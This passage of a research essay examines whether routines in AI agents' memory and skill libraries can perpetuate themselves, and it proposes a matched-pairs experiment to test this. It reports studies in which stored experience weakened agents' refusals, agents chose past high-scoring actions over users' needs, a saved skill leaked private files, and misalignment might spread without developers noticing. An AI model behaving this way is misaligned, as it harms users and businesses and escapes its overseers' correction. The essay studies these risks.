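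Deliberate preservation against a developer's wishes is harder, because the model has to avoid notice. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos argued that the model couldn't make and secretly carry out long-term plans well enough to spread misalignment without Anthropic noticing fairly quickly. Mallen largely agreed and thought such spread quite unlikely in current models, but expected models to overcome this limitation soon. Blind selection doesn't require secrecy or planning, so improvements in those abilities affect it less.

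### What the evidence shows

Redwood Research's 2025 essay called memetic spread speculative and said that "we haven't seen clear concrete examples of it". Since then, researchers have published several studies of agents whose memories made them behave worse. Such a study is evidence of self-perpetuation only if it also shows that a routine's own effects helped it last or spread.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean harmful changes that arise as agents learn from experience. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on real software problems for three rounds and summarised its strategies. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them. By the researchers' measure of attack success, the share of requests for which it produced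 working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

This shows that memories from ordinary work can weaken a model's safety training. It doesn't show selection, since the question was how the summaries affected the agent, not which ones lasted. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents whose memory stays fixed once they are in use from agents that keep adding to it. Only memories in the second kind of agent could go through repeated rounds of selection.

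Another experiment by Shao and colleagues comes closer. They wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the model a history of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had worked well before, and the model recommended them to someone who had been shot. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well in the past over what the user or the business needed.

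A service agent's habit of offering refunds could sustain itself even though it costs the business money. Refunds please customers, pleased customers give good ratings, and a library that keeps highly rated routines would keep this one. But in this experiment, the researchers wrote the histories themselves and measured the model's next action. They saw similar behaviour when they simulated 100 rounds of conversation with a customer-service agent, but they measured how often the agent acted against someone's interests, not how long each memory lasted.

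Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tracked stored skills across tasks in 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills. Each agent worked through 18 related tasks, half of them harmful by design, and updated its library after every three tasks. The researchers then cleared everything except the library and gave the agent three harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as a standard skill. Much later, someone asks only for the usual hooks, and the agent adds the one that leaks the files.

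All 21 combinations produced unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over to the harmless tasks. The researchers had checked beforehand that an agent without the library handled those tasks safely, which is good evidence that the skills caused the harm. The unsafe step persisted because it was part of a useful procedure. Nothing suggests that the step itself made the agent more likely to keep the skill. The researchers also made the effect more likely to appear by choosing patterns that had already produced unsafe skills or harmful behaviour in a trial run. With only six updates, the experiment was too short to show much about long-term selection.

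The results also support two of the reasons for expecting a small effect. Without safeguards, the agent OpenClaw retrieved an unsafe skill in 35.3% of the final tasks but caused harm in only 21.3%. It therefore did no harm in at least about 40% of the tasks where it retrieved an unsafe skill, perhaps because it declined to follow the skill. When Mao and colleagues added a system that checks skills for unsafe steps and considers risk when choosing and deleting them, unsafe retrieval fell to 8.7% and harm to 4.0%. Designers can therefore change which skills persist by changing the criteria. The system also counts harm against every skill in the prompt, so it can penalise a harmless skill for harm that another skill caused.

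The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists several more studies, with summaries such as "Experience update creates policy drift" and "Skill library reroutes tasks". Both describe changes in an agent's behaviour that can happen without any routine promoting itself. Attackers can also plant memories. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that all 40 of their test attacks persisted in Hermes.

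Mallen's closest real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research describes this as a trait that arose by chance and spread through the internet while the model was in use. If Grok read posts about the name and then repeated it, those posts helped produce more like them. But the posts were public, people could also repeat the name, and no skill library was involved in selecting which text was kept.

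The table adds some cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Unearned credit or persistence? | Self-promotion? |
|---|---|---|
| H59 in Eurisko | Yes | Yes, by Lenat's account |
| Unhelpful Python sentence retrieved with a useful one | Yes | No sign of it |
| LightGBM rule that stayed after the agent changed models | Yes | No sign of it |
| Wrong database queries that the agent graded as correct | Yes | Possibly, through imitation |
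| Unsafe steps in Mao and colleagues' skills | Yes | No sign of it |
| High-scoring shortcuts in Shao and colleagues' test cases | Plausible | Plausible, but not tested |
| Loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding agent | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lessons that got worse as Zhang and colleagues' agents rewrote them | Not tested | No sign of it |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" | Unclear | Possibly, through public posts |

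Routines that persist without having earned it are fairly well documented. The only clear case of a routine promoting its own survival is more than 40 years old, and none of the studies of language-model libraries was designed to detect such behaviour.

### An experiment with matched pairs

A direct test would compare equally useful routines that differ in whether they contain a recommendation to reuse them. None of the studies above made this comparison, so the test described below is a proposal.

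Researchers would write roughly 60 routines for different jobs and make two versions of each, with identical steps. One version would end with a sentence such as "This routine works well, so keep it and use it again for similar files," and the other with a neutral sentence of the same length. A third version could praise a different routine, to check whether any encouraging text has the same effect.

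The researchers would first have to confirm that the versions help equally. They could run each version on saved tasks with known answers, have the agent load it every time, and compare the results with runs that leave the routine out. If the routines succeed about 90% of the time, it would take roughly 600 runs of each version to show that their average success rates differ by less than five percentage points. Spread over 60 routines, that is about ten runs of each version per routine.

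They would then put the versions into otherwise identical libraries, give the agents the same tasks in the same order, and repeat the experiment under several retention rules.

| Retention rule | When the recommendation could help |
|---|---|
| Delete at random | Never |
| Delete the least recently used | If it makes the agent load the routine more often |
| Keep the highest success rates, using known answers | If it changes which tasks the agent uses the routine for |
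| Keep the highest success rates, using the agent's own grades | Also if it makes the grades more generous |
| Let the model choose what to delete | If the model believes the recommendation |
| Keep the largest causal contributions, measured on fixed tasks | Never |

Random deletion would be a check on the set-up, since any consistent difference in survival under that rule would have to come from something other than the recommendation. If the self-recommending versions lasted longer under the other rules despite helping equally, they would meet the definition of self-perpetuating routines. Comparing the rules would also help show why they lasted longer. For example, a gap that appeared only when deletion depended on the agent's own grades would suggest that the recommendation influenced the grading.

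The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the effect. If the survival rates were 90% and 95% per round, as in the earlier example, 60 pairs would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference under a given rule. Nearly every pair would lose at least one member within 30 rounds. The researchers should also count later routines that repeat the recommendation, because it could spread to new files even if the original didn't last.

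A positive result would show that libraries can favour self-promoting routines once they exist, but not that agents write them unprompted. To test that, researchers would let agents build libraries from scratch and record what share of new routines contain text recommending their own use. They would compare this with the share among routines that survive pruning and among routines written after the agent had read the survivors. A second group of agents would write new routines without seeing any old ones, to show whether agents pick up self-promotion from earlier routines or would write it anyway.
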